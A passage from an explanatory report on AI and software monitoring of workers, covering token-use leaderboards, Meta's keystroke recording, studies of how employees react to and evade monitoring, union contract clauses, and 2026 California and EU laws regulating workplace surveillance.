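Rankings of employees by AI use had similar trouble. An employee at Meta built a leaderboard that covered more than 85,000 colleagues and named the 250 who used the most tokens, according to Huxiu's *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on American press reports. The top user used about 281 billion tokens in thirty days. The leaderboard closed two days after the press reported on it. Amazon shut down its own ranking after employees raised their scores by giving the AI pointless tasks. Human Resources Director's *Amazon’s failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026) treats the episode as a warning against rewarding volume.

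The count can be wrong even when nobody is manipulating it. In Huxiu's *AI使用纳入绩效考核* (2026), a programmer at an internet company in Shenzhen, in southern China, says colleagues post screenshots every day to complain that the company's system has classed code they wrote with AI as handwritten. At one Shenzhen company, AI has to produce more than 80 per cent of a programmer's code, and falling short affects the quarterly review. Misclassified code could make a programmer miss such a target despite using AI as much as required.

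Huxiu reports that 26 Meta employees have sued the company, alleging that it considered employees' AI use when choosing whom to lay off in May 2026 and kept counting it while people were on sick or parental leave. A court would have to decide how much the figures influenced the layoffs.

Employers have begun to change what they reward, partly because heavy AI use is expensive, according to The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026). *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (Stoller, 2026) describes how the cybersecurity company Mimecast grades its employees on AI but gives them no credit for the time it saves.

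### Who else gets the data?

Many smaller employers buy their monitoring software from specialist companies. In 2026 researchers at Northeastern University, Vanderbilt and the University of California, Berkeley tested nine widely used products, including Hubstaff, Time Doctor 2 and When I Work. They signed up as an employer, set up the software for workers, logged in as an employee and captured all the data the websites and apps sent to other companies.

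All nine products shared workers' names, email addresses and employers with outside companies, including Facebook, Google and Microsoft. The researchers counted 121 instances of this. Data on online activity, such as the pages a worker visited, went to 145 outside web domains. Three products could track a worker's exact location at any time, possibly even after the worker had clocked out. The researchers don't list productivity scores among the data they saw being sent out. They chose products that small employers can easily sign up for, so the results may not apply to a system that a company like Amazon builds for itself.

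In April 2026 Meta told its American staff that it would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related programs, and take occasional screenshots, to train its AI models. The models performed poorly on ordinary computer tasks, such as choosing from a dropdown menu, and the company wanted examples of people doing them. A spokesman told Reuters that Meta would not use the data to assess performance and had safeguards for sensitive content.

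Even if Meta kept that promise, employees had another reason to worry, because its software recorded how they did their jobs so that a machine could learn to do them. Taylor's investigators had also studied how skilled men did their jobs, by timing them, but they did it so that managers could set the method and the pace. That week, when Meta was about to lay off a tenth of its staff, Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, wrote to employees about a future in which "our agents primarily do the work" and people direct and review it.

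Meta paused the programme in June after leaving sensitive data exposed (Stan, 2026, *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*). In September, Business Standard described it as suspended, after employees had protested and a leak had exposed the collected data inside the company (*Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*, 2026).

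## How do individual workers respond to AI monitoring?

Meta's employees protested together, but a worker acting alone can only put up with monitoring, quit or get around it. Researchers have mostly asked people how monitoring makes them feel or what they would do about it. Their answers can mislead, as the truckers' early threats to quit over the electronic logbook did. A few recent studies record what people did.

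### Does it matter who is watching?

*Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments on whether people react worse to monitoring by software than by a human supervisor. In the first, 107 Americans described one occasion when a person had monitored and evaluated them, and one when AI had. They remembered feeling less free under the AI (2.81 against 3.32 on a seven-point scale) and having a stronger wish to criticise the monitoring, game it, avoid it or find another employer (3.54 against 2.93). Both gaps are about a third of a standard deviation, which is modest. The two occasions may also have differed in other ways. For example, the AI might have been monitoring an exam, while the person might have been a friendly boss.

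Schlund and Zitek then had 157 students think up ideas for a theme park over Zoom, first in groups and then alone. Some believed that a research assistant was watching their work, and others that an AI was. After three minutes, each group got the same message that it was not producing enough ideas. The "AI" was only a Zoom account with that label, so the students were reacting to their belief about who was judging them. Of those who believed an AI was watching, 31 per cent later criticised the monitoring, compared with 7 per cent of those who believed an assistant was. When working alone, students in the AI group came up with 6.1 ideas on average, compared with 8.4 in the assistant group.

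In the earlier experiment, the human assistant had dropped in to speak to the students, while the AI account stayed in the room throughout. Schlund and Zitek removed that difference and repeated the experiment with 117 people. The gaps shrank but remained. About 12 per cent criticised the AI and nobody criticised the human, and the AI group produced an average of 6.2 ideas, against 7.7 in the human group. Schlund and Zitek count the lower output as resistance, but nerves could equally explain it. The feeling of lost freedom statistically helped to explain the complaints, but not the lower output.

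Their last experiment is the closest to a real job. They asked 814 American adults to imagine working in telephone sales for a company that analysed a sample of their calls. The company used either software or a person, either to evaluate performance or to give feedback that would help the worker improve. The table shows how strongly people said they would want to quit, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Purpose of the analysis | Software | Person |
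|---|---|---|
| Evaluating performance | 5.20 | 4.92 |
| Helping the worker improve | 4.34 | 4.55 |

When the purpose was evaluation, monitoring by software raised the wish to quit by 0.28 points compared with monitoring by a person, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.072). Changing the purpose to coaching lowered the wish to quit by 0.86 points under software and 0.37 under a person. The purpose of the recordings therefore mattered more than whether software or a person listened to them, at least to people imagining the job.

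The purpose of monitoring may also explain why earlier research pointed the other way. In five experiments, Raveendhran and Fast (2021), in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, found that people accepted tracking more readily when only software did it, because they worried less about being judged negatively. They studied tracking that people experience as information about themselves. Tracking by software alone is more private if nobody else sees the results, but it loses this advantage once a boss sees the score. Similarly, Wolff and Niessen found that 886 people who read descriptions of monitoring systems felt more anxious about evaluation and were less willing to accept a system when managers could see the data, according to FAU's *Article published* (2025).

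Later studies mostly find that people dislike AI in a supervisor's role, though not in every setting. *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) combined 73 samples totaling 24,578 people. It found that people considered algorithmic decisions less fair, trusted them less, and found employers who used them less attractive. The samples include job applicants, who have not yet worked under the system they are judging. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a 2024 study on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, that found no significant difference between AI and human managers in workers' performance, motivation, perceived fairness or willingness to continue. Mechanical Turk workers rarely deal with a human manager, so they may have lost less by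 having an AI one than office workers would.

### Stress, output and rule-breaking

In 2022, Daniel Ravid and colleagues published a meta-analysis of laboratory and workplace studies covering more than 23,000 people. Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* reports that they found no correlation between the amount of monitoring and people's performance. Monitoring of every kind tended to raise stress.

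Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, reached much the same result from 70 samples. Monitoring had a correlation of −0.01 with performance, −0.10 with job satisfaction, 0.11 with stress and 0.09 with counterproductive behaviour, such as deliberately working slowly or wasting the employer's resources. These effects are small, since a correlation of 0.1 means that monitoring accounts for about 1 per cent of the differences between people. But the correlation with stress was 0.16 in workplaces and zero in laboratories. Laboratory experiments probably understate how monitoring feels at work, because participants, such as students folding paper aeroplanes for a few minutes, have no pay or job at risk.

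An average effect of zero can hide gains and losses that cancel out, so it doesn't show that monitoring is useless. *Electronic Monitoring at Work* (König, 2024) suggests this as a reason for the small effects. According to Siegel and colleagues, it could happen when people concentrate on the parts of the job that the employer measures and neglect the others. Some truckers did this by driving faster to keep to their legal hours. Randomised trials also show that monitoring can change the behaviour it targets. *Is This Really Kneaded?* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2026) lists five such trials with benefits. In one of them, airline captains used less fuel when they had a limit to meet.

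Several researchers have argued that monitoring makes people break more rules. *Monitoring your employees at work may actually make them slack off* (Mellor, 2022) reports a study in which monitored employees were more likely than others to break rules. Chase Thiel, one of the study's researchers, told BRINK that people under constant observation stop feeling in control of their choices, and so feel less responsible for them. He added that the effect was weaker in organisations where employees felt well treated.

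This explanation is plausible, but an employer may also monitor people more closely because they were already breaking rules. All but one of the samples behind Siegel and colleagues' figure for counterproductive behaviour came from outside the laboratory, where cause and effect are hard to separate. In an older trial that avoided this problem, Nagin and colleagues persuaded a call-centre company to vary how often it checked for bad calls. They got the opposite result, with suspicious calls falling when checks increased. Some employees did not respond to the checks, apparently because they thought they ought to behave honestly anyway. Checks therefore seem to deter the particular offence they look for, while resentment may show up in conduct that nobody is checking.

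Both meta-analyses date from 2022, before employers could cheaply have a language model score every conversation. More recent trials have mostly tested how managers introduce monitoring. In *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, Kala and Lyons (2025) hired people in an online labour market and randomly decided whom to monitor and whether to explain the decision by citing the person's earlier productivity. Monitoring made no significant difference to output on average, but output fell significantly when workers were given no reason for the decision, whether it was to use monitoring or to drop it.

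Scientific American reports that, among remote workers on the freelance site Upwork, top performers who could turn off the monitoring software but were not told why produced nearly 20 per cent less. Output did not fall among top performers who were told they had earned the freedom. The drop in the first group does not show that the software had kept people working, since output should then have fallen in both groups. According to UC San Diego, where Lyons works, high performers given the freedom were no more satisfied with the job and said they would rather have had more money.

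### Do people quit?

In *It's Always a Losing Game* (Sum, Shi and Fox, 2024), people named quitting more often than any other tactic for responding to workplace surveillance. The study identified 783 relevant Reddit posts, analysed 200 of them closely and included interviews with ten workers. But people who post about surveillance are probably angrier about it than their colleagues, and writing about quitting is easier than doing it.

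Friebel and colleagues have rarer evidence because they counted how many workers left. They worked with a German bakery chain of 145 stores, where staff filled in checklists on everything from when the bread came out of the oven to whether they had smiled at a customer. The company surveyed employees about which checklists wasted the most time, then dropped two of them in a randomly chosen half of its stores. Sales in those stores rose by 2.7 per cent. Food waste and theft did not increase, and undercover shoppers rated the stores the same as before.

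Removing the checklists did not change the overall quit rate, because its effects on two groups offset each other. Store managers, who filled in many of the forms and knew the job well, became much less likely to leave. Workers without vocational training became more likely to leave, perhaps because the checklists had told them what to do. Experienced workers can therefore resent the same controls that help new ones.

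Workers filled in these checklists themselves, and no software scored them, so the trial is weak evidence of how many people AI monitoring would drive out. Removing monitoring may also have a different effect from introducing it, because anyone who could not bear the checklists had presumably already left the bakery.

Turnover in a monitored warehouse or call centre is harder to interpret than the bakery trial, because people may also leave when the work is tiring and repetitive or when a temporary contract ends. The mills' turnover figures have a similar problem, since they do not distinguish dislike of discipline from the number of other jobs nearby. To isolate the effect of monitoring, an employer would have to introduce it at some sites but not others and compare who left, much as the bakery did when it removed monitoring from some of its sites.

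Low turnover would not prove that workers are content. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) summarises research on Amazon which suggests that algorithmic monitoring works best on people who are not used to stable employment and have no other job to go to. Such people may stay for lack of a better option, as many handloom weavers did.

### Tricking the scanner

Cheon and Erickson studied Amazon's American warehouses for two years, following workers' online communities and interviewing 16 workers. Workers described many ways to make the software record something other than what they were doing.

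| What the worker does | What the software records |
|---|---|
| Logs out of the scanner for five minutes when the assigned route is too long | An unclaimed route, which it gives to somebody else |
| Prints the barcodes for items and shelves, then scans them while standing still | A picker moving quickly around the warehouse |
| Scans one book and its shelf ten times, then shelves ten copies together | Ten very fast stows |
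| Opens the menu screen before going to the toilet | No gap since the last scan |
| Asks a neighbour to come over and stow an item | Continuous work |
| Clocks in from elsewhere with an app that fakes a phone's location | Arrival on time |

Some of these tricks hurt other people. A picker who rejects a long route leaves it for a colleague, whose rate then suffers. The ten books are harmless if the worker counts them correctly, but after a miscount Amazon's records no longer match the shelf. Amazon's French warehouses used a signal for scans too close together, which might catch this trick.

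Other tricks get the job done with less effort. The woman who printed barcodes said that pickers who didn't had to keep making the same trips back and forth on the computer's instructions. Because the rate didn't account for weight, she also picked large numbers of chocolate bars early on so that she wouldn't be penalized for the time she later spent on heavy items such as popcorn machines.

Cheon and Erickson compare the tricks with the "work games" that the sociologist Michael Burawoy described in a factory where he worked. The men there competed to beat their quotas, which relieved the boredom, gave them a sense of control and produced more for the employer. An Amazon worker who tricks the scanner has likewise accepted that the rate matters and is trying to achieve it. This helps explain how evasion and monitoring can coexist for years, as they did in trucking. But the study relies on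 16 people who volunteered to talk, so it can show that these tricks exist but not how many of their colleagues use them.

One worker told Cheon and Erickson that managers also manipulate the figures, often hiding hours in the system to make their own output per hour look better. Crowley's clerks did something similar, but to help the men rather than themselves.

In offices, people fake activity instead of scans. Sum and colleagues found workers using mouse jigglers, devices or programs that move the cursor so that monitoring software records someone as active. Others deliberately slowed down, and call-centre workers made themselves appear busy. Ravid told Scientific American about people who occasionally tap the keyboard while reading a book at lunch. These accounts don't show how common such evasion is, and software that counts keystrokes can't measure it, because it records successful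 evasion as work. The employees at the medical-device company who padded their AI use with pointless queries are better evidence of scale, since the company could check what they had typed.

People who work for online platforms have less chance to talk to one another, so they have found help elsewhere. On Mechanical Turk, customers who post tasks can reject finished work and refuse to pay. Sum and colleagues describe how workers use Turkopticon, a site two academics built for them, to review these customers and warn one another about the bad ones. Cheon and Erickson cite research on Upwork freelancers who use outside websites to protect themselves from the platform's controls, and a study of food-delivery couriers who learned from friends and fellow couriers how to choose their tasks, hours and vehicles. Couriers who share such advice are making the best of the dispatch system, and are not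 necessarily cheating.

Workers can also hold back what they know. Cullen and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, showed 1,039 employed Americans videos about AI at work. Everyone saw what AI could do, but only some learned that employers can train it on data from monitoring their staff. Those who learned this chose to share less of their expertise because they were worried about their careers. It was an online experiment, so they weren't withholding anything from their actual employers. But their motive was similar to that of the engineers who jeered at fast workers, since both groups feared that the employer would use their best work against them.

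Cullen and Li found that workers' favourite remedy was for each person to own the data about their work. In their economic model, this would stop people from holding back but could leave everybody worse off. Once one worker sells their data, the employer can train an AI on it and needs the other workers less. They conclude that workers would do better to own the data collectively.

### When workers accept it

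Some workers welcome monitoring. In *The power of precision*, Deng, Lu and colleagues surveyed employees in conventional jobs several times and found that algorithmic monitoring and performance assessment were associated with a stronger sense that the organisation was fair and, through that, with greater well-being. Employers who measure work carefully may also be fair in other ways, and repeated surveys can't fully rule out that explanation. Still, the result is plausible, because monitoring could help employees who work harder than the colleagues who get the credit.

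Workers may also accept monitoring because it protects them. Cheon and Erickson mention research in which women doing gig work felt safer because a platform was tracking the job. Scientific American reports that an Australian mining company reduced fatigue-related accidents almost to zero with headbands that track brainwaves, but this doesn't show that miners liked them. People may think a safety system is effective and still object to it. In *Let Me Check on You* (2026), a representative sample of 2,172 Dutch adults rated workplaces that were identical except for how they monitored safety. They thought AI was as effective as human supervisors, but they expected the job to be less satisfying and meaningful, and considered AI less respectful of privacy and dignity. Adding human supervisors to the AI did not improve the ratings.

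The Amazon interviews show why monitoring software often fails to protect workers from a biased boss. When the scanner records idle time by mistake, a manager decides whether to clear it. One woman's record showed an hour's break she had not taken. Her manager believed her, which she attributed to being on good terms with management. Another worker said managers sometimes accepted his account and sometimes gave him a warning. The software counted everyone in the same way, but managers could show favouritism when they corrected the count. A worker's chance of a fair result therefore depends on how the employer handles appeals as well as on the accuracy of the sensors.

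Errors also matter more when the person checking them doesn't know the context. Van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025), in *Algorithmic surveillance and workers’ compliance*, argue that whether online workers comply with monitoring or resist it depends on decontextualisation, meaning that the system judges their actions apart from the circumstances. Amazon workers made the same complaint when they objected to a single rate for easy and difficult items, and to a rate that counted their fifteen-minute break against them, so they had to work faster afterwards to make up for it.

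Schlund and Zitek's last experiment suggests that employers could avoid much of the resentment by using the data for coaching. Studies in which people received real feedback are less encouraging. In Siegel and colleagues' analysis, monitoring with feedback had a stronger link with stress (0.27) than monitoring without it (−0.02), and a stronger negative link with job satisfaction. Only four samples measured stress under feedback, and only two measured satisfaction, so these figures could easily change. The samples without feedback all came from laboratories, so the setting may explain part of the difference. But all except one of the samples with feedback came from real workplaces, whereas the telephone sales staff only imagined theirs. One Amazon worker's screen showed her units per hour all day. The number went up and down and was not always accurate, and she said that this put "too much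 pressure on a number in my mind". Even if an employer calls such a display coaching, workers will judge it by what happens when their number is low.

Explaining monitoring to workers has the most consistent support. Ravid's meta-analysis found that people who understood how their employer monitored them, and what it would do with the data, thought their treatment fairer and were more satisfied with their jobs than people who had little explanation or say. An early version, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), had also concluded that employers could expect better attitudes if they monitored openly and less invasively. Kala and Lyons's experiment found that an explanation can affect output as well as opinions. But people may still resist monitoring when they understand its purpose, as the truckers did when they fought the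 logbook in court.

The bakery chain not only explained its checklists but also asked its staff which ones were worth keeping. Before the trial, it asked regional managers to predict which stores would do better without the checklists. Sales rose by 5 per cent and fewer trained workers quit in the stores they picked, about half of the total, while neither changed in the rest. Afterwards, the chain abolished one checklist, which staff found demeaning, in every store and restored the other, which helped them coordinate production.

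## What have unions and lawmakers done about AI monitoring?

The German bakery chain chose to ask its staff which checklists to keep, but where an employer doesn't ask, workers need a contract or a law to change how it monitors them. American unions have won clauses on monitoring for a minority of their members, and California passed three laws on it in 2026. Most of these measures restrict what an employer may record or how it may use a score, and very few limit how fast people have to work.

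### What union contracts contain

The best evidence on contracts comes from a survey reported in *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026). In January and February 2025, the polling firm YouGov interviewed 1,634 American union members and asked them which of six kinds of clause they believed their contract contained. Thirty-eight per cent picked at least one, 20 per cent said their contract had none, and 42 per cent didn't know.

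The table covers the 985 members who remembered when their union last negotiated. It shows the percentage who reported each clause.

| The contract requires the employer to | All | Contract from 2021 or earlier | Contract from 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify workers before introducing monitoring | 20.6 | 30.1 | 21.4 |
| Explain how it will use the data | 16.6 | 25.1 | 18.3 |
| Let workers dispute decisions made with the data | 16.6 | 21.2 | 19.6 |
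| Limit what it collects | 14.6 | 17.3 | 15.2 |
| Give workers access to the data | 13.0 | 17.3 | 13.8 |
| Let workers correct the data | 11.9 | 16.8 | 14.0 |
| **At least one of these** | **34.7** | **51.5** | **36.0** |

The oldest contracts are the most likely to have monitoring clauses, which is odd if unions are reacting to AI. Only 158 people in the survey had a contract that old, so chance may explain part of the gap. Unions were also bargaining over cameras and GPS long before language models, and the survey question covered any electronic monitoring. Among newer contracts, the share with such clauses has risen, from 23 per cent for those negotiated in 2022 to 36 per cent for 2024–25.

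Hertel-Fernandez could not observe whether employers followed the clauses. He asked members whether they understood how tracking tools affected their jobs, and 49 per cent agreed that they did. Only 38 per cent agreed that they had meaningful input into the technology at work, and the most common answer to that question was "strongly disagree". After adjusting for sector, union and background, he found that members who reported a monitoring clause scored 0.55 points higher for understanding and 0.75 points higher for input, on a five-point scale.

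Those are large gaps, but he does not claim that the clauses caused them. A member who goes to union meetings is likely to know the contract better and also to feel more listened to. Members with a right to correct their data reported both more understanding and more influence, while members whose contracts limited data collection did not report more of either. Perhaps people are more likely to notice when they fix an error than when their employer doesn't collect data.

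Unions that had prepared to strike were about 7 percentage points more likely to have a clause, as were unions that invited ordinary members into bargaining sessions. Workers in transport, warehousing and retail report a lot of monitoring, but union members in those sectors are not the most likely to report clauses.

Most workers have no union contract that could include a monitoring clause. According to the Economic Policy Institute, union contracts covered 36.4 per cent of public-sector workers and 6.8 per cent of private-sector workers in 2025. Hertel-Fernandez found no large difference between the two sectors in the share of members who reported a clause. If the 38 per cent figure holds for both, about one private-sector worker in forty has a contract that mentions monitoring.

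### Agreements over tracking and scores

UPS, the American parcel company, has tracked its drivers for years, and their union, the Teamsters, has bargained over how managers may use the data. The national contract bars the company from dismissing a driver solely on GPS data, unless the driver meant to defraud it. In 2023, after members voted by 97 per cent to authorise a strike, UPS also agreed not to install cameras that face the driver. Pay was the larger issue in that dispute, but the cameras were one of the drivers' main complaints.

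Hotel workers in Las Vegas came within days of a strike that November. Many hotels use software that assigns cleaning and maintenance jobs and reorders them as guests check in. The Culinary Union's settlements with the big casino companies gave members the right to bargain over technology that tracks their location or their messages to each other. This is weaker than the UPS wording because it requires the companies to negotiate but does not set limits on what they may do.

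According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Research shows unions dampen support for right-wing populism*, a major German telecommunications union reached an agreement that restricted managers' access to individual workers' performance data. This addresses a problem seen in the experiments, where people minded tracking more once a manager could see the results. German unions also start from a stronger position because an employer there needs the consent of its works council, which employees elect, before it installs equipment that can monitor their conduct or performance.

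Many American newsroom contracts have AI clauses, though few readers would call them monitoring clauses. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) reports that the NewsGuild, a journalists' union, has 85 to 90 contracts that mention AI. At Politico, its members used their contract to force management into arbitration. Unlike a company policy, a union contract lets an arbitrator hold the employer to its promises.

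Meta's employees had no union contract when they protested against the recording of their keystrokes, and the company suspended the programme. This is the clearest recent case of technology workers organising against monitoring. Jon Schleuss, the NewsGuild's president, therefore slightly overstated the case when he told Axios that "Without a contract and without a union, you have no say." But a data leak may have influenced Meta's decision as much as the protest did, and nothing obliges the company to keep the programme switched off.

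### A veto and a narrower law

Unions also went to state legislatures, because a state law would cover workers without a union contract. *Evaluating Trends and Challenges in State Regulation of Workplace Technologies* (Khan and Bernhardt, 2025) describes broad bills on monitoring and algorithmic management that unions put forward in California, Massachusetts and several other states in 2025. None became law that year. California's SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", came closest.

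SB 7 would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people, and required them to give employees and job applicants written notice when they used AI in decisions about them. Its author, state senator Jerry McNerney, said that some systems had led employers to fire people by mistake, and Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the state's union federation, also argued for the bill, saying "Bosses should have souls" (BenefitsPRO, 2025).

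Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025. In his veto message, quoted in the National Law Review, he shared the concern about harm to workers but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses "using even the most innocuous tools". He also thought that forthcoming rules from the state's privacy agency would cover part of the problem, according to Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025). This was his weakest reason because, according to Khan and Bernhardt, the agency had significantly weakened those rules that year in response to opposition from the technology industry.

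McNerney tried again with SB 947, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 after legislators had cut it considerably. The table compares the June description of the bill in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) with the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026).

| | June 2026 | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Who it protects | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
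| Check on a decision that relies mainly on software | Independent investigation by a person | A person corroborates it, and may use the same data |
| What the worker can request | A copy of up to 12 months of data | A description of the data |
| Predicting behaviour | Not allowed for any employment decision | Not allowed if the employer punishes workers for using their legal rights |

CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), which tracks each version, shows that legislators also removed the right of workers to sue for damages.

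From 1 July 2027, an employer in California may not discipline or dismiss anyone based solely on the output of an automated decision system, meaning software that turns data into a score, classification or recommendation. If the employer relies primarily on such an output, a person has to corroborate it. A reviewer who finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading must set it aside. The worker gets the decision with a written notice that has to name someone to contact. Employers also may not use these systems to infer protected characteristics such as religion or disability.

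An Amazon worker in Washington state got a warning for 34 minutes of idle time after several trips to the toilet. A manager had already reviewed the software's figure and excused part of it. If the same thing happened in California in 2028 and SB 947 applied, the manager's review might well satisfy the law, and the worker would gain notice and a description of his data. But the law excludes calculators and databases, so an employer could argue that it doesn't apply because a total of idle minutes is only a count.

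The law also does not define "primarily". An employer who treats the score as one factor among several does not have to notify the worker, who may then never learn that there was a score. The wording favours workers more in court, where an employer proven to have used an automated system has to show that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

Only the state Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce SB 947. Each violation carries a $500 penalty and possible damages. The bill does not apply where a union contract explicitly waives it and provides its own protection from algorithmic management. It also exempts some aircraft, defence and national security work where a federal rule or contract makes the system necessary. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office called it the first such law in the country (*Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure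 Human Oversight*, 2026).

### Emotions and bathrooms

Newsom signed two laws about surveillance on the same day. Neither specifies a starting date, so both should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for California laws.

GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) describes a bill that bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict an employee's emotional state, or to collect data from the brain and nervous system. CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) shows that earlier versions also restricted facial recognition, analysis of how people walk, and attempts to infer traits such as religion or disability. The penalty is up to $500 per violation. Legislators removed the right to sue from this bill too, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*.

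The exception for safety is badly worded. The law does not prohibit a tool used "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* summarises an earlier version, which allowed safety tools only if they did not infer emotions or collect neural data. An employer could read the final wording as permission to do both for safety. The headbands that an Australian mining company used to detect fatigue from brainwaves would test this wording, because they collect neural data, which the law bans, for a purpose that it seems to allow.

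Lawmakers narrowed AB 1331 the most. Fisher Phillips' *The 3 Biggest Concerns for California Employers* describes an earlier version that covered break rooms, cafeterias, lounges, and workers' homes and cars, and would have required employers to switch off monitoring tools during breaks. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026), covers bathrooms. Employees may leave tracking devices outside unless they have to stay available during a break. Employers may require them to carry an identity badge or personal alarm, as long as it contains no AI and does not detect sound or video.

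The law also lets employers check when a worker enters and leaves the bathroom. They could therefore still time each visit, and the Amazon worker's warning was about time. California already banned audio and video recording in workplace toilets, so AB 1331 mainly extends that ban to other kinds of sensor.

The coalition behind the October 2026 report on monitoring in California counted these laws as a win. According to Lansing, it also wants workers to have a right to know when and how an employer uses the software, a right to appeal, and the power to enforce the rules themselves. All three laws allow stronger local protections, and the coalition's members are working on local rules in four regions of the state.

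### What employers object to

The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition to SB 947. Grocers, hospitals, counties and cities, which also employ many people, joined it in opposing AB 1883.

One complaint about SB 7 was its cost, and it had some force, because an employer with 10,000 staff would have had to tell all of them about routine software. Under SB 947, the employer has to write only to the people it disciplines or dismisses mainly because of a score. Someone still has to check each of those cases, but a lack of time to check a dismissal is a poor reason to let software decide it.

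Employers had a better case on security. Fisher Phillips pointed out that the early version of AB 1331 would have required them to disable monitoring during rest breaks, whatever the risk to their computer systems. Hourly staff are paid during those breaks and usually don't clock out, so the software could not detect when to stop. Legislators dropped the requirement. The Senate committee that examined the bill also accepted that monitoring may improve employers' productivity and security (Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1331* (2025)).

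Dishonest workers who know exactly what triggers a flag can stay just below it, but secrecy does not prevent fraud either. Amazon workers discovered that opening a menu before going to the toilet hid the gap, and the carriers that erased driving time had bought a service to do it. An employer can also explain what it records and what the consequences are without publishing every threshold.

Some definitions were too broad. The June version of SB 947 defined predictive behaviour analysis as any system that predicts a worker's "behavior, beliefs, or intentions", and barred employers from using it for decisions that included schedules. That would have covered a program that estimates who is likely to call in sick on Christmas Eve. The final law is narrower and excludes spam filters, firewalls and antivirus software, which should ease concerns about harmless tools.

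Supporters of the bills can answer the argument that monitoring improves safety and efficiency with cases where the software was wrong. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 947 describes a company whose AI cameras penalised delivery drivers when other cars cut them off, costing some drivers their bonuses. Blaming the wrong driver does not make the road safer, but the example supports a right to contest the score more than a ban on the cameras.

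### Europe's rules

Since 2 February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's guidelines apply the ban only to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing, so it does not cover software that infers anger from the wording of an email. California's AB 1883 is not limited to biometric data, so its ban is wider, though its penalties are far smaller.

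The EU's directive on platform work covers people who get their jobs through an app, whom SB 947 left out. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, or collect data about them when they are not working. For a courier, losing an account amounts to dismissal. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the worker can demand an explanation and a review.

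The French data protection regulator's case against Amazon changed less than the size of the original fine suggested. A court reduced the fine and objected to how long Amazon kept its data, but it let the warehouses go on measuring the same things.

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 *Plan to Make Work Pay* that employers would have to consult and negotiate with unions or elected staff representatives before introducing surveillance technology. This resembles the German approach, although a duty to negotiate is weaker than a works council's veto. How much workers gained would depend on how well they were organised.

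### Limits on the pace of work

California has had a law on warehouse quotas since January 2022, and New York, Washington, Minnesota and Oregon later passed their own. In California, large warehouse employers must give each worker a written description of every quota. They may not enforce a quota that prevents workers from taking their breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules. Workers who think a quota has prevented any of these can ask for the last 90 days of their own speed data. SB 947 leaves these rules intact.

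The quota laws do not set a maximum speed. An employer can still demand the 600 packages an hour that some Amazon workers reported, unless that speed breaks a safety rule.

Even this modest law was hard to apply. In 2024 California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for 59,017 violations at two warehouses, at $100 each. Amazon argued that it had no fixed quotas because it compared workers with their peers. The commissioner replied that the law was meant to prevent exactly that kind of system, and Amazon appealed. SB 947 could run into the same problem, since it also depends on whether an employer's system fits a definition. But the fine shows that small penalties can add up when an agency counts every worker.

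The platform directive comes closer to regulating pace directly. It bars platforms from using automated systems in ways that put "undue pressure" on workers or endanger their health. It sets no numerical limit, so national authorities and courts will have to decide how much pressure is too much.

| What the measure limits | Contracts | Laws |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Notice and explanation clauses | SB 947's notices, written descriptions of warehouse quotas |
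| Intrusive data | German limits on managers' access, no cameras facing UPS drivers | AB 1883, AB 1331, the AI Act's emotion ban, the French limit on storage |
| Automated dismissal | UPS's GPS clause | SB 947, the platform directive |
| Pace of work | Older agreements on production standards | Warehouse quota laws, in part, and the directive's rule on undue pressure |

Limits on the pace of work are the rarest protection. Hertel-Fernandez did not include them among the six clauses in his survey, so it does not show how many contracts have them. None of the 2026 California measures addresses pace, and the quota laws cover only warehouses.

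The likely reason is that a notice costs an employer very little and a human check on dismissals somewhat more, while a limit on speed reduces the output that the monitoring was meant to raise. Parliament similarly shortened the mill day but left the speed of the machines to the owners. American clothing and car workers won a say over production standards in the twentieth century, but they had unions that could stop the work, and few private-sector workers have one now.

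## Which features of the factory history do not transfer?

Monitored workers today differ from mill hands in more ways than having weak unions. They can vote, have lived by the clock since school, and may work for an employer who will soon need fewer of them. Several economists and historians still think the comparison is worth making.

### The argument for the comparison

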